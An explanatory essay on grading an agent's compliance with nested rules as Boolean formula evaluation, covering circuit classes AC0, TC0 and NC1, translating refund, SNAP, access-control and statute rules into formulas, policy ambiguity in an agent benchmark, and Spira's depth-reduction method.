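# Grading Compliance with Nested Rules as Boolean Formula Evaluation

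## Rules, formulas and the depth of circuits

Grading for compliance means deciding, from a record of what an agent did, whether the agent followed a written rule. The agent may be a clerk or software, such as a language model that answers customers and can issue refunds. The grader may be a person, a program or another language model. Many of these rules consist of simple conditions joined by "and", "or", "if" and "unless". Logicians call such combinations Boolean formulas, and computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly how hard it is to find a formula's value once the values of its parts are known.

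Suppose a grader has the log of a conversation in which an airline's agent paid a refund, and must judge whether the agent followed this rule: refund the ticket if the fare is flexible, unless the passenger missed the flight, unless a doctor's note explains the absence or the airline had moved the departure. The grader first determines from the log whether the fare was flexible, whether the passenger missed the flight, whether there is a doctor's note, and whether the airline moved the departure. Each of these elementary yes-or-no conditions is a leaf check. The grader then combines the four answers according to the structure of the rule to reach the verdict, which is whether the agent complied.

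A grader can answer the leaf questions correctly but combine the answers wrongly, or the reverse. Suppose that the fare was flexible, the passenger missed the flight, there is no doctor's note, and the airline had moved the departure. A grader who gets all four answers right but stops at "missed the flight, so no refund" will fail an agent that complied. Another grader may overlook the notice about the departure and reach the same wrong verdict, despite combining the answers correctly. Rereading the log would help only the second grader. Complexity theory covers only the combining step and takes the leaf answers as given, so it leaves out what may well be the harder half of the work when the log is long and messy.

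### From checklist to formula tree

Some rules combine their leaf checks in a very simple way. An airline might require its agent to check the caller's identity, confirm the booking number, state the amount, obtain consent and log the call. This rule is a flat conjunction, so the agent satisfies it exactly when all five independent leaf checks hold. Five yes-or-no answers have 32 possible combinations, and only one passes. A grader can check the items in any order and stop at the first "no".

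In the refund rule, by contrast, whether one answer affects the result depends on the others. The rule has four leaf checks, and seven of the 16 possible patterns of answers permit a refund. The doctor's note makes a difference only if the fare was flexible, the passenger missed the flight and the airline kept to its schedule. Rules of the form "A unless B unless C", where each level adds one condition and one further exception, are called exception chains. The refund rule is a short chain with two alternatives at its end.

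Buss, Cook and colleagues (1990), in *An optimal parallel algorithm for formula evaluation*, build up formulas step by step. The constants 0 (false) and 1 (true) are formulas. If X and Y are formulas, then so are (NOT X), (X AND Y) and (X OR Y). Nothing else is. A rule has named conditions where this definition has constants, but the difference is slight, since a grader who has settled the leaf checks can write in a 0 or a 1 for each. With A for the flexible fare, B for the missed flight, C for the doctor's note and D for the moved departure, the refund rule becomes

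A AND (NOT B OR C OR D).

Under its rule formula, the fare must be flexible, and the passenger must have caught the flight or have one of the two excuses.

One can draw the formula as a tree with an AND at the top. The AND's left branch is the leaf A, and its right branch is an OR with the leaves NOT B, C and D below it. The grader evaluates the tree by writing the answers at the leaves and working upwards. In the case above, the OR receives 0, 0 and 1 and yields 1. The AND then receives 1 and 1 and yields 1, so the refund was due, and the agent complied.

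Nesting depth is the number of alternating AND and OR layers between the top of the tree and its deepest leaf, counted after all the NOTs have moved down to the leaves. The refund rule has depth two. The checklist has depth one, however many items it has, because an AND directly under another AND merges with it. (Buss and colleagues count levels of parentheses instead, which makes a long string of ANDs look deeper than it is.) "A unless B unless C unless D" becomes A AND (NOT B OR (C AND NOT D)), which has depth three, and every further "unless" adds a layer.

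### Circuits, and why depth is time

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, without loops, that takes truth values as inputs. Each gate computes the AND, OR or NOT of the values that reach it, and the last gate's value is the circuit's output. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

A formula tree is a circuit in which each gate passes its value to at most one other gate. In a general circuit, one gate may feed many others. A rulebook that defines "eligible passenger" once and uses the definition in six clauses has this more general form. The restriction matters because, as Buss and colleagues note, evaluating arbitrary circuits is among the hardest problems that an ordinary step-by-step computer can solve in a reasonable time, and nobody expects it to have the fast parallel solution that formulas have.

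A circuit's depth measures its running time if every gate takes one unit of time and signals cross the wires instantly, which Buss and colleagues state as the standard model. All gates whose inputs are ready work simultaneously, so the time to reach an answer depends only on the longest path through the circuit. To check that all 1,024 items on a list are satisfied, a circuit of two-input AND gates uses 512 gates in the first layer, 256 in the next, and so on down to one. A clerk doing these operations one at a time would need 1,023 steps, while the circuit needs ten. Doubling the list adds one layer, so depth grows logarithmically with the number of items. No circuit of two-input gates can do this check in fewer layers, because an output at depth d can depend on at most 2^d inputs.

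Any single circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so complexity theorists study families with one circuit for each input length n and ask how size and depth grow with n. Size is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Theorists also require that a simple program can write out the nth circuit because, as Buss and colleagues point out, families without any such condition could "compute" things that no computer can. For a grader, the main consequence is that the classes below apply to unlimited collections of rules rather than to single rules. A particular rule with twelve leaf checks has a fixed circuit of fixed depth, so it is neither hard nor easy in this sense.

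### Three classes of circuit

AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve when their AND and OR gates take any number of inputs. Checking that every box is ticked is in AC0, because a single AND gate, in one layer, can do it for any number of boxes.

TC0 has the same limits on depth and size but also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates let circuits count. For example, one majority gate can check the rule "at least 5 of 12 boxes ticked" if its inputs are the twelve boxes and four extra inputs that are always 1. Five ticks then make nine 1s out of sixteen, which is a majority, while four ticks make eight, which is only a tie.

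"At least 5 of 12 boxes" can be checked without a majority gate by giving each of the 792 possible sets of five boxes its own AND and joining them all with an OR. The same method needs about 138 billion ANDs for "at least 20 of 40". TC0 is a separate class only because no fixed-depth arrangement of ANDs and ORs avoids this rapid growth in the general case.

NC1 contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth can solve with two-input gates. Buss and colleagues place sorting and adding n numbers in this class. It also contains the evaluation of nested formulas, which a grader does when it combines leaf answers under rules that vary from one case to the next, some nested two deep and some twenty. Conversely, one can rewrite any NC1 circuit as a formula of polynomial size and logarithmic depth, so NC1 is, in effect, the class of problems that shallow formulas can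 express.

### What is proved and what is only believed

AC0 is strictly contained in TC0. Every AC0 circuit is also a TC0 circuit that uses no majority gates, but some TC0 circuits compute functions that no AC0 circuits can. In the early 1980s Ajtai, and independently Furst, Saxe and Sipser, proved that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, which is whether the number of ticked boxes is odd. They cannot compute majority either. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) recount in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* that researchers had exponential lower bounds by the end of that decade, meaning that a constant-depth circuit of ANDs and ORs for such a problem must grow exponentially with the input.

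TC0 in turn lies inside NC1. A small circuit of two-input gates can count how many of its inputs are 1 in logarithmic depth, so such a circuit can replace each majority gate. Because a TC0 circuit has a fixed number of layers, the total depth after the replacement is still logarithmic.

Nobody knows whether this second inclusion is strict. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the separation of TC0 from NC1 as widely believed but still a fundamental open problem. The belief is reasonable, but existing proofs fall far short of establishing it. The main theorem of Chen and colleagues shows that a certain function needs almost n^2.5 gates in threshold circuits with just two layers. This was the first advance in about ten years, but n^2.5 is still polynomial, and the function comes from a class far larger than NC1. In the slides of an April 2026 talk, Chen,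 Tal and Wang (2026) say it is a big open problem whether even NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions one can check in exponential time, contains problems outside TC0.

Long-held beliefs in this field can also turn out to be wrong. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture on which hundreds of studies rely. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that the conjecture's two originators are helping to organise an independent review. Another claim from late 2026 concerns general circuits that detect duplicates in a list. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that an OpenAI paper contains a lower bound on the size of these circuits. The bound has not yet been verified, and even if it holds, it does not separate TC0 from NC1.

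### Reduction, completeness and the formula value problem

A reduction is a translation. It turns every question of one kind into a question of another kind with the same answer, so that anyone who can answer the second kind can answer the first. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) has a handy specimen, which turns Boolean formulas into arithmetic. Replace NOT X by 1 − X, X AND Y by X × Y, and X OR Y by 1 − (1 − X) × (1 − Y). The refund rule becomes

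A × (1 − B × (1 − C) × (1 − D)),

and with the answers 1, 1, 0 and 1 from the case above this gives 1 × (1 − 1 × 1 × 0) = 1, as it should. Evaluating arithmetic expressions is therefore at least as hard as evaluating formulas.

The translation must take little computation. Otherwise it could solve the original problem itself and output a trivial one, and the reduction would not show that the target problem is hard. For NC1, the usual requirement is that AC0 circuits can do the translation. (The arithmetic example needs slightly more, since its translation runs in TC0.) A problem is NC1-complete, and therefore as hard as any problem in NC1, if it belongs to NC1 and every problem in NC1 reduces to it through such a limited translation.

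The general form of the grader's second job is the formula value problem, which is to decide whether a Boolean formula is true given the truth values of its leaves. Buss (1987), in *The Boolean formula value problem is in ALOGTIME*, proved the problem complete for a class of very fast parallel computations that coincides with NC1. Buss, Cook and colleagues later gave a simpler proof that recasts evaluation as a game between two players.

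The theorem places formula evaluation in NC1, so the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the formula's length, however deeply the formula nests. AC0 circuits cannot evaluate all formulas. If they could, they could also compute parity by first translating it into a formula, which would contradict the 1980s theorem that they cannot. TC0 circuits are believed to be unable to evaluate all formulas either, but this has not been proved. It is equivalent to the claim that TC0 differs from NC1, because if TC0 circuits could evaluate all formulas, every problem in NC1 would be in TC0.

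Proving that formula evaluation takes at least n^1.01 wires at every constant depth, a surprisingly modest bound, would settle the matter. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online collection of open problems last checked on 10 August 2026, cites Allender and Koucký for this result. The best bound of this sort is for parity, and its exponent falls from about 1.17 at depth two to 1.01 at depth five and 1.0002 at depth ten. The exponent approaches 1 as depth grows, but settling the matter would require it to stay at 1.01 or above.

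All of this applies to the general case, where formulas can have any shape and any depth of nesting. A flat conjunction needs only one AND gate, and other restricted families of rules, such as exception chains, may also be easier.

Circuit depth matters for language models because a model applies a fixed number of layers to its input, however deeply the rule in that input is nested. Chen and colleagues observe that TC0 captures what constant-depth neural networks can compute, so the open question of whether TC0 equals NC1 also affects which rules such a model could combine before it generates any output.

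## Writing a rule out as a formula

A grader can combine leaf answers only after someone has turned the rule's wording into a formula, and companies and legislatures seldom write their rules that way. Suppose an airline gives its agents this instruction:

*Refund the ticket if the passenger booked it within the last 24 hours. Also refund it if the fare is flexible, unless the passenger has flown one leg, unless the airline cancelled the rest of the trip or the passenger has a documented medical reason.*

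### From wording to formula

The translator starts by listing the leaf checks and giving each a letter. In this rule, h means the passenger booked within 24 hours of asking for the refund, f means the fare is flexible, u means the passenger has flown one leg, c means the airline cancelled the rest of the trip, and m means the passenger has a documented medical reason. Someone who has never read the rest of the rule should be able to answer a leaf check from the record. "Was the passenger entitled to a refund?" is not a suitable leaf check, because answering it requires applying the rule.

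The next step is to find the routes, any one of which is enough, and the joint requirements, which must all hold. OR connects routes, and AND connects joint requirements. The two routes in the refund rule are the recent booking and the flexible fare with its exceptions. English conjunctions are a poor guide to which operator to use. "Refund passengers with flexible fares and passengers with medical reasons" contains an "and" but describes two routes, so it needs an OR. It helps to ask whether a passenger who meets only one of the conditions gets a refund.

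Each "unless" then becomes AND NOT. In logic textbooks, "A unless B" often means only that A holds when B does not, with nothing settled for the cases where B holds. In a rule it usually means more, namely that B takes the entitlement away. "Refund if f, unless u" is therefore f AND NOT u. But in this rule the exception has exceptions of its own. A flown leg blocks the refund only if neither excuse applies, so the thing to negate is u AND NOT(c OR m). The whole rule becomes

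R = h OR (f AND NOT(u AND NOT(c OR m))).

The parentheses also fix the scope of every exception, which the English leaves ambiguous in two places. First, the formula applies the flown-leg exception only to the flexible-fare route. If the exception applied to both routes, the formula would be (h OR f) AND NOT(u AND NOT(c OR m)). The two versions disagree about a passenger who booked this morning, has already flown one leg and has neither excuse, which covers two of the 32 possible patterns of answers. Common sense doesn't settle which version is right, so the translator has to ask whoever wrote the rule. Second, the formula attaches the second "unless" to the first. If both exceptions applied directly to the flexible fare, that route would read f AND NOT u AND NOT(c OR m), and the airline could escape a refund by cancelling the flight. The translator can dismiss this reading because nobody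 would intend it.

Suppose a passenger bought a flexible ticket months ago, flew the outbound leg and then fell ill, while the return flight operated normally. Then h = 0, f = 1, u = 1 and c = 0. If there is a doctor's letter, m = 1, so c OR m is 1 and NOT(c OR m) is 0. The exception, u AND 0, is then 0 and its negation is 1, so f AND 1 is 1 and R is true. Without the letter, m = 0, so NOT(c OR m) is 1 and the exception, u AND 1, is 1. Its negation is 0, so f AND 0 is 0, and because h is also 0, R is false.

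Moving the NOTs down to the leaves gives h OR (f AND (NOT u OR c OR m)), which has a nesting depth of three.

### Compliance is a different formula

R determines whether a refund was due. Compliance also depends on what the agent did, so the last step adds a leaf p, which is true if the agent paid the refund. The airline may have meant either of two duties. "Pay only if a refund is due" is written NOT p OR R, and the agent breaks it by paying when R is false. "Pay whenever a refund is due" is written NOT R OR p, and the agent breaks it by withholding payment when R is true.

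| Refund due (R) | Refund paid (p) | "Pay only if due" | "Pay whenever due" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | kept | kept |
| yes | no | kept | broken |
| no | yes | broken | kept |
| no | no | kept | kept |

An agent can comply perfectly with "only if" by never paying anyone, and with "whenever" by paying everyone. If an airline wants both duties, p must equal R in every case. The choice between "only if" and "whenever" also affects the formula's depth. NOT p OR R still has depth three, but NOT R OR p has depth four, because negating R swaps its ANDs and ORs, which puts the new OR above an AND.

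When no refund is due, the agent complies with "pay whenever due" whatever it does, because no duty to pay has arisen. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. A common mistake is to translate "if R, pay" as R AND p, which fails the agent in every conversation where no refund was due. Vacuous passes do distort statistics, however. If refunds are due in 50 of 1,000 conversations, an agent that never pays still complies in 95 percent of them, so the grader should report results separately for the 50 where a refund was due.

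### A benefits rule with eleven exemptions

Real rules have the same ingredients in larger quantities. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the largest food-assistance programme in the United States, has a special rule for students. In the text on eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, as of August 2026, anyone enrolled at least half-time in higher education is ineligible unless one of eleven exemptions applies. With e for the enrolment and x1 to x11 for the exemptions, a person passes the student test if

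NOT(e AND NOT(x1 OR x2 OR ... OR x11)),

which is the same as NOT e OR x1 OR x2 OR ... OR x11. This is an "only if" condition. A student who passes still has to meet the programme's other requirements, such as the income limits.

Several exemptions contain formulas of their own, so the overall formula is more nested than it looks. The fifth covers students who work at least 20 hours a week, either in paid employment or in self-employment that earns at least 20 times the hourly federal minimum wage. The sixth covers students in work-study jobs, but it lapses between terms if the break lasts a month or more and the student doesn't work during it. The sixth therefore requires NOT(long break AND NOT working), which has the same structure as the flown leg and its excuses. The ninth covers students who care for a child aged 6 to 11 when the state agency has found no adequate child care that would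 let them attend class and also meet the work requirements of the fifth or sixth exemption. A translator who takes the exemptions one at a time will miss the ninth's dependence on the fifth and sixth.

The most deeply nested part of the rule covers students placed in a course through a SNAP employment and training programme. The placement counts if the course belongs to a vocational programme and that programme is designed to take at most four years, or if the course offers only remedial or similar basic teaching. The operators on this branch, from the top, are OR, AND, OR, AND, so the whole rule has depth four.

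Even a correct formula omits conventions needed for the leaf checks. States may average the 20 hours over a month or a term. A student who alternates between 30-hour and 10-hour weeks qualifies in a state that averages, but may fail in one that checks each week separately. Under the State of Connecticut's *7 CFR § 273.5(b)*, a student counts as under 18 through the end of the month of their 18th birthday. A grader using only the federal text might enter a 0 for a student who turned 18 last week, while a Connecticut caseworker would enter a 1.

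A language model can now also write the first draft of such a formula. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, had a model encode California's version of the SNAP rules, including student status. For 50 appeal cases, they then used a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of constraints, to test whether the reasons counties gave applicants were consistent with the law. A contradiction means the stated reason does not justify the decision, but the decision may still be right. The same distinction matters in grading when an agent makes the correct refund decision but explains it badly.

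### Rules that outrank other rules

Software that controls access to files and services often uses lists of small rules and a separate instruction for resolving conflicts between them. The best-known standard for such policies is XACML. OASIS, a standards body, published version 3.0 in January 2013. Each XACML rule has a condition and an effect, which is either Permit or Deny. A policy groups rules and names the algorithm that combines their results. A policy set groups policies, can also contain other policy sets, and names its own combining algorithm, so the structure can nest to any depth.

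Under the "deny-overrides" algorithm, a single Deny defeats any number of Permits, as Axiomatics' *Combining algorithm* puts it in its summary of the options. If P is the OR of the conditions of all the Permit rules and D is the OR of the conditions of all the Deny rules, access requires P AND NOT D. Under "first-applicable", the order of the list decides, and the first rule whose condition holds gives the result. The refund rule fits this format well:

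1. Permit if the booking is less than 24 hours old.
2. Deny if the fare is not flexible.
3. Permit if the airline cancelled the rest of the trip.
4. Permit if there is a documented medical reason.
5. Deny if the passenger has flown one leg.
6. Permit.

Under first-applicable, this list gives the same answer as R in all 32 cases. The passenger with the doctor's letter matches none of the first three lines and receives the refund at line 4. Under deny-overrides, the list reduces to f AND NOT u, and line 5 denies that passenger the refund. Under permit-overrides, where any Permit wins, line 6 gives everyone a refund. A grader therefore needs both the list and the combining algorithm to know what the rule is.

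Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, uses a fixed priority. According to its *The difference between explicit and implicit denies*, a Deny statement overrides any Allow statement, and a request that matches neither is refused by default. The two kinds of refusal look alike to the user, but adding an Allow statement fixes only the default refusal. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, the permissions attached to a user and those attached to a resource in the same account form a union, so either is enough unless something denies the request. If I is the user's permission, S is the resource's and D is a denial, access is (I OR S) AND NOT D. A permissions boundary, which caps what a user may do, instead forms an intersection with the user's own permissions, according to other AWS documentation. If B is the boundary, access is I AND B AND NOT D.

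Even a standard devoted to combining rules can be hard to translate into a formula. XACML defines the meaning of its policies in English paragraphs. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson argue that this leads to misinterpretation and ambiguity, so they wrote a formal definition.

### A statute as a logic program

Lawyers and computer scientists tried this kind of translation long before anyone graded language models. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) describe how Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. They estimate that the complete act comes to about 500 rules in an extended form of the logic behind Prolog, a programming language whose rules have the form "A if B and C and ...". All the conditions in a rule must hold for it to establish its conclusion, and rules with the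 same conclusion are alternative ways to reach it. A self-contained part of the act, with about 150 rules, ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The team also suggested applying the method to airline refund rules.

Section 11 of the act has the same structure as the flexible-fare route. It makes certain people citizens on the day the act takes effect, but people who meet condition P do not become citizens unless they also meet condition Q. The team defined "prevented" as P AND NOT Q and added "not prevented", or NOT(P AND NOT Q), to the conditions of the main rule.

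The team formalised much of the act by trial and error. The first clause makes a child born in the United Kingdom a citizen if a parent is a citizen or has settled there, and the team initially gave this rule the conclusion "x is a British citizen". Two subsections later, the act depends on which provision made someone a citizen, so the team had to add the provision and the date to the conclusion. Section 47 lets parents legitimise a child by marrying later, so the team also had to replace "x is a parent of y" with "x is a parent of y on date z" wherever it occurred. A grader who formalises only the clause at issue can misread it, because a provision many pages later can change what it means.

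The word "not" caused the hardest problem. For most exceptions, the program treated a condition as false if every attempt to prove it failed, a convention called negation as failure. This is reasonable if the file contains everything relevant. It gives the wrong result for the act's provision on newborns found abandoned in the United Kingdom, whom the law presumes to have a qualifying parent unless someone shows the contrary. The natural translation requires NOT(not born to a qualifying parent). If the parents are unknown, the program cannot find a qualifying parent, so it treats the child as not born to one and refuses citizenship, the opposite of the intended result. The team worked around this by having the program ask a human user about the parents' status, but only once both parents had been identified.

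US tax law is also well suited to being written as formulas. Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020), in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, observe that its sections typically open with a general rule and continue with exceptions. They translated simplified versions of nine sections into Prolog by hand, and the program answered all their test cases correctly. The numbered paragraphs of those sections nest up to six levels deep, with an average of 3.6. Those figures describe the layout of the text, which can be more deeply nested than the formula.

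### When exceptions override one another

In the Nationality Act program, the general rule has to mention its exceptions. Defeasible logic, a family of formal systems for rules that admit exceptions, keeps them separate. Each rule supports its conclusion only provisionally, and a ranking determines which rule prevails when two applicable rules conflict. The refund rule becomes five rules, each of which outranks those before it:

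1. By default, no refund.
2. If f, refund.
3. If u, no refund.
4. If f and (c or m), refund.
5. If h, refund.

With this complete ranking, the five rules give the same verdicts as R, but defeasible logic makes exceptions easier to add. The airline writes one new rule and ranks it, without reworking the parentheses. Defeasible logic also exposes undecided rankings. If nobody has decided whether rule 5 outranks rule 3, it reaches no conclusion about the passenger who booked this morning and has already flown a leg without an excuse. A Boolean formula would give that passenger one answer or the other, with no sign that the ranking was undecided.

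*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) describes Catala, a programming language for statutes that uses a related system called prioritised default logic. Before running a program, a Catala programmer has to rank the rules that might clash.

### Unclear wording, judgement and missing facts

Yadamsuren and colleagues mainly study a gap that no ranking in the statute fills. Section 121 of the US tax code lets home sellers keep some profit tax-free. Couples who have to sell early, for example because of a new job, get a reduced amount, based on the limit in one of two paragraphs, "whichever is applicable". The section doesn't settle which limit applies when the spouses qualify to different degrees. For a husband who had lived in the house since 1996 and a wife who had lived there for a year, the two readings give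 $500,000 and $375,000. (A regulation has since adopted the method that produces the lower figure.) The researchers wrote both readings in Prolog and had the program identify cases in which the results differ. The same method works when the scope of an "unless" is unclear or when a rule mixes "and" and "or" ambiguously. "Refund if the fare is flexible or the airline cancelled and the passenger wrote in" could be f OR (c AND w) or (f OR c) AND w, where w means that the passenger wrote in. The results differ only for passengers with flexible fares who did not write in, so those are the cases to ask the rule's author about.

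Some leaf checks need judgement, however the formula is written. The Nationality Act uses phrases such as "good character" and "reasonable excuse" without defining them. Sergot and colleagues had their program assume that such conditions hold and include them in the answer, so it would report that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. A grader can do the same when it is unclear whether a pharmacy receipt counts as a documented medical reason, and return "compliant if the receipt counts". This shows which point is in dispute, but someone still has to decide it.

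Facts can also be missing, so three-valued logic adds the value "unknown" to true and false. An AND is false if any input is false, an OR is true if any input is true, and otherwise one unknown input makes the result unknown. The negation of unknown is unknown. Suppose the log does not show whether the passenger who fell ill had a doctor's letter. If the airline cancelled the return flight, c OR m is true anyway and the refund was due. If the flight operated, R is unknown and the grader has to look for the letter. When the same leaf occurs more than once, the method can return unknown for a formula whose value is certain, such as "m OR NOT m", which is always true. The grader can check for this by trying both values of the leaf and seeing whether the result changes.

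XACML has a similar value, Indeterminate, and a fourth, NotApplicable, for policies that do not concern the request. According to Axiomatics' *Combining algorithms*, permit-overrides returns Permit if any result is Permit, otherwise Indeterminate if any is Indeterminate, otherwise Deny if any is Deny, and otherwise NotApplicable. Apart from NotApplicable, this is the three-valued OR. Another algorithm, "deny-unless-permit", turns every result except Permit into Deny. A grader who may answer only "pass" or "fail" must also decide how to score missing evidence, and should do so deliberately. NotApplicable suits conversations in which a conditional duty never arose.

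### Ambiguous policies scored as agent error

If a benchmark accepts only one reading of an ambiguous policy, agents that follow another reading lose points. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, measured this effect in τ²-bench. In this benchmark, language-model agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and their actions are compared with a single approved answer. Cao read both policies clause by clause before looking at any agent's behaviour and found 17 places where a competent agent could justify more than one action, 15 of them in the airline policy. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 then each attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks four times, giving 1,968 runs. Five of the ambiguities affected seven of the airline tasks, and none affected a shop task.

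One ambiguous rule covers vouchers for delayed flights. The agent can offer $50 per passenger "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The change or cancellation can be read strictly, as one of the joint requirements, or leniently, as a description of what usually happens first. The approved answer in task 27 follows the lenient reading, and all 12 runs of that task failed. In one run, GPT-5 changed the flights because it treated the change as required, then issued a voucher for the approved $150. It scored zero because the approved answer did not include the flight change. Three of the 12 runs, all by Kimi, ended in repeated tool errors, so the ambiguity does not explain every failure.

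Another ambiguity arises when a leaf check doesn't specify the time at which it should be evaluated. Passengers may not change basic economy flights, but they may upgrade the cabin. The policy doesn't specify whether a ticket that began as basic economy still counts as basic economy after the upgrade. The approved answer to task 32 lets the passenger upgrade and then change flights, but the approved answer to task 45 does not. In another task, it is unclear whether the agent is merely allowed to offer compensation or required to. A business-class passenger complains about a delay without clearly asking for a change, and the policy doesn't specify whether the agent should offer her a voucher unprompted. Under the benchmark, the correct response is not to offer one.

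Across the three models, the success rate was 37 percent on the seven affected tasks and 51 percent on the other airline tasks. GPT-5 scored 32.1 percent on the affected tasks and 64.5 percent on the others, while the other two models each scored about five points lower on the affected tasks. Excluding the seven tasks increases GPT-5's lead over Kimi from 12.5 to 16.2 points. The models were also less consistent on the affected tasks, with an average variance between repeated attempts of 0.110, compared with 0.068 on the other tasks. An even split between success and failure would give a variance of 0.25.

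Cao argues that the seven tasks cannot simply be harder, because if they were, the strongest model should have been affected least. The argument has some force, but it rests on only 28 runs per model across seven tasks. Cao's confidence intervals also resample runs rather than tasks, so they understate how much one odd task could shift the result. Better support comes from the next version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, in which the maintainers revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven. A random choice of 29 tasks would include all seven only 1.6 percent of the time.

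The maintainers changed the customers' instructions and the approved answers but not the policy. So the upgrade route is still right in task 32 and wrong in task 45, now because one customer asks for it and the other refuses it. Cao would instead add a sentence to the policy telling agents not to suggest an upgrade to get around a restriction unless the customer explicitly asks. This adds one leaf check to the formula, "the customer asked for it", which settles both tasks and any future ones.

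The two ambiguities in the shop's policy did no harm because the software prevented agents from acting on them. Once an agent modifies an order, the order's status changes and the system rejects further changes. The airline's system does not check whether a passenger qualifies for a cancellation or a voucher, so those decisions depend on how the agent reads the policy. Where the text supports several readings, Cao recommends accepting several outcomes. A grader can do this by writing one formula for each defensible reading and failing the agent only if it violates all of them.

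## How a nested formula is evaluated in logarithmic depth

A clerk who evaluates a rule formula from the leaves up needs n − 1 steps for n leaves, one for each two-input AND or OR. With enough processors working in parallel, the number of steps falls to the number of levels of operators. A perfectly balanced formula with 1,024 leaves has ten levels. If every operator instead joins one new leaf to everything below it, there are 1,023 levels, and extra processors save no time.

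Exception chains have this lopsided form. The rule "A unless B unless C", continued up to a last exception I, becomes

a AND (b OR (c AND (d OR (e AND (f OR (g AND (h OR i))))))).

Here a, c, e, g and i mean that their conditions hold, while b, d, f and h mean that theirs do not. The formula has nine leaves, eight operators and eight levels.

### Cutting a lopsided formula near the middle

In 1971 Spira showed how to rewrite any formula so that its number of levels grows only with the logarithm of its length. Khrapchenko found the same result independently, according to *Towards Optimal Depth-Reductions for Algebraic Formulas* (2023). The method picks out a subformula G that contains between a third and two thirds of the leaves. While some processors evaluate G, others work out what the whole formula F would come to if G were true, and what it would come to if G were false. With F1 and F0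 for those two results,

F = (F1 AND G) OR (F0 AND NOT G).

The value of G then determines which of the two answers is used. This is faster because F1 and F0 can be evaluated at the same time as G.

A suitable G always exists. Beame and Biswal (2008), in *Formula Size, Circuit Depth, and Parallel Complexity Classes*, find it by starting at the top of the tree and repeatedly moving to the branch with more leaves, stopping at the first subformula with at most two thirds of all the leaves. The subformula one step above G has more than two thirds of the leaves, and G has at least half of those, so G has more than a third of the total.

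In the nine-leaf chain this search stops at the subformula that begins with d, which has six leaves. Any size from three to six will do, and the subformula one level further down, with five leaves, splits the chain more evenly. So let

G = e AND (f OR (g AND (h OR i))).

The rest of the chain is a AND (b OR (c AND (d OR G))). If G is true, d OR G is also true, and the rest simplifies to F1 = a AND (b OR c). If G is false, the rest simplifies to F0 = a AND (b OR (c AND d)). For example, when a and c are true and b and d are false, F1 is true and F0 is false, so the verdict depends on G.

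G has four levels, F1 has two and F0 has three. Joining them takes two more, because the NOT in front of G can move down to the leaves without adding a level. The rewritten formula therefore has six levels, compared with eight before. G is still a chain, and rewriting it as

(e AND f) OR ((e AND g) AND (h OR i))

reduces it from four levels to three, which brings the whole formula down to five. At least four are necessary, since three levels of two-input operators can reach only eight leaves.

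For longer formulas, Spira's method makes the same kind of cut in G, F1 and F0, then in their parts, and so on. Each cut leaves pieces with at most two thirds of the leaves and adds two levels. Beame and Biswal derive from this that a formula with L leaves needs at most 1 + 2 log₃⸝₂ L levels. For nine leaves this bound is 11 levels, which is worse than the original chain's eight. The bound is lower than a chain's depth only from 16 leaves up, but for 1,000 leaves it is 35 levels instead of 999. *Reduction of Depth of Boolean Networks with a Fan-In Constraint* (1977) gives a better construction for formulas of ANDs and ORs, which needs about 1.81 log₂ L levels, or 18 for 1,000 leaves.

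The rewritten formula is longer. In the example, the first cut alone increases the number of leaves from 9 to 17, because G, a, b and c each occur twice. Spira's formulas can grow to about the square of the original length. *Size-Depth Tradeoff for Boolean Formulae* (Bonet and Buss, 1994) reduced the growth to n^α for any α above 1, such as n^1.1, while keeping the depth logarithmic. A circuit doesn't need the copies, because one gate can feed several others, so its size can stay proportional to n.

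### Brent's version for arithmetic

Spira's method prepares an answer for each possible value of G, which works because G can only be true or false. An arithmetic expression can have infinitely many possible values, so Brent (1974), in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, prepared coefficients instead. If an unknown X replaces one part of an expression made of additions and multiplications, the whole expression equals B × X + C for some B and C that don't involve X. For example, 3 × (2 + 5 × X) equals 15 × X + 6. Some processors can compute B and C while others compute X.

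The same idea works in logic, with AND as multiplication and OR as addition. For instance, a AND (b OR X) equals (a AND X) OR (a AND b). The rewritten G above has this form, where h OR i is the unknown, e AND g is the multiplier, and e AND f is the constant.

Brent had to place the cuts so that no piece had more than one unknown. Buss and colleagues point out that a careless choice of cuts can leave a piece with about log n unknowns, which makes the method useless. A piece with ten yes-or-no unknowns, for example, would need 1,024 prepared answers. Brent avoided this by making each new cut in a piece above its existing unknown, so the upper part has only the new unknown and the lower part has only the old one.

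### The cost of finding the cuts

For a single rule, one can make the cuts once and use the rewritten formula for every case. This takes an ordinary computer only polynomial time, and *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) still relies on Spira's theorem in that form. In the formula value problem, however, the formula is part of the input. The circuit is built before the formula is known, so it has to find the cuts itself. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Boolean Formulas, NC1, and M-Programs*, warn that the existence of a balanced formula does not by itself give a logarithmic-depth circuit for this problem.

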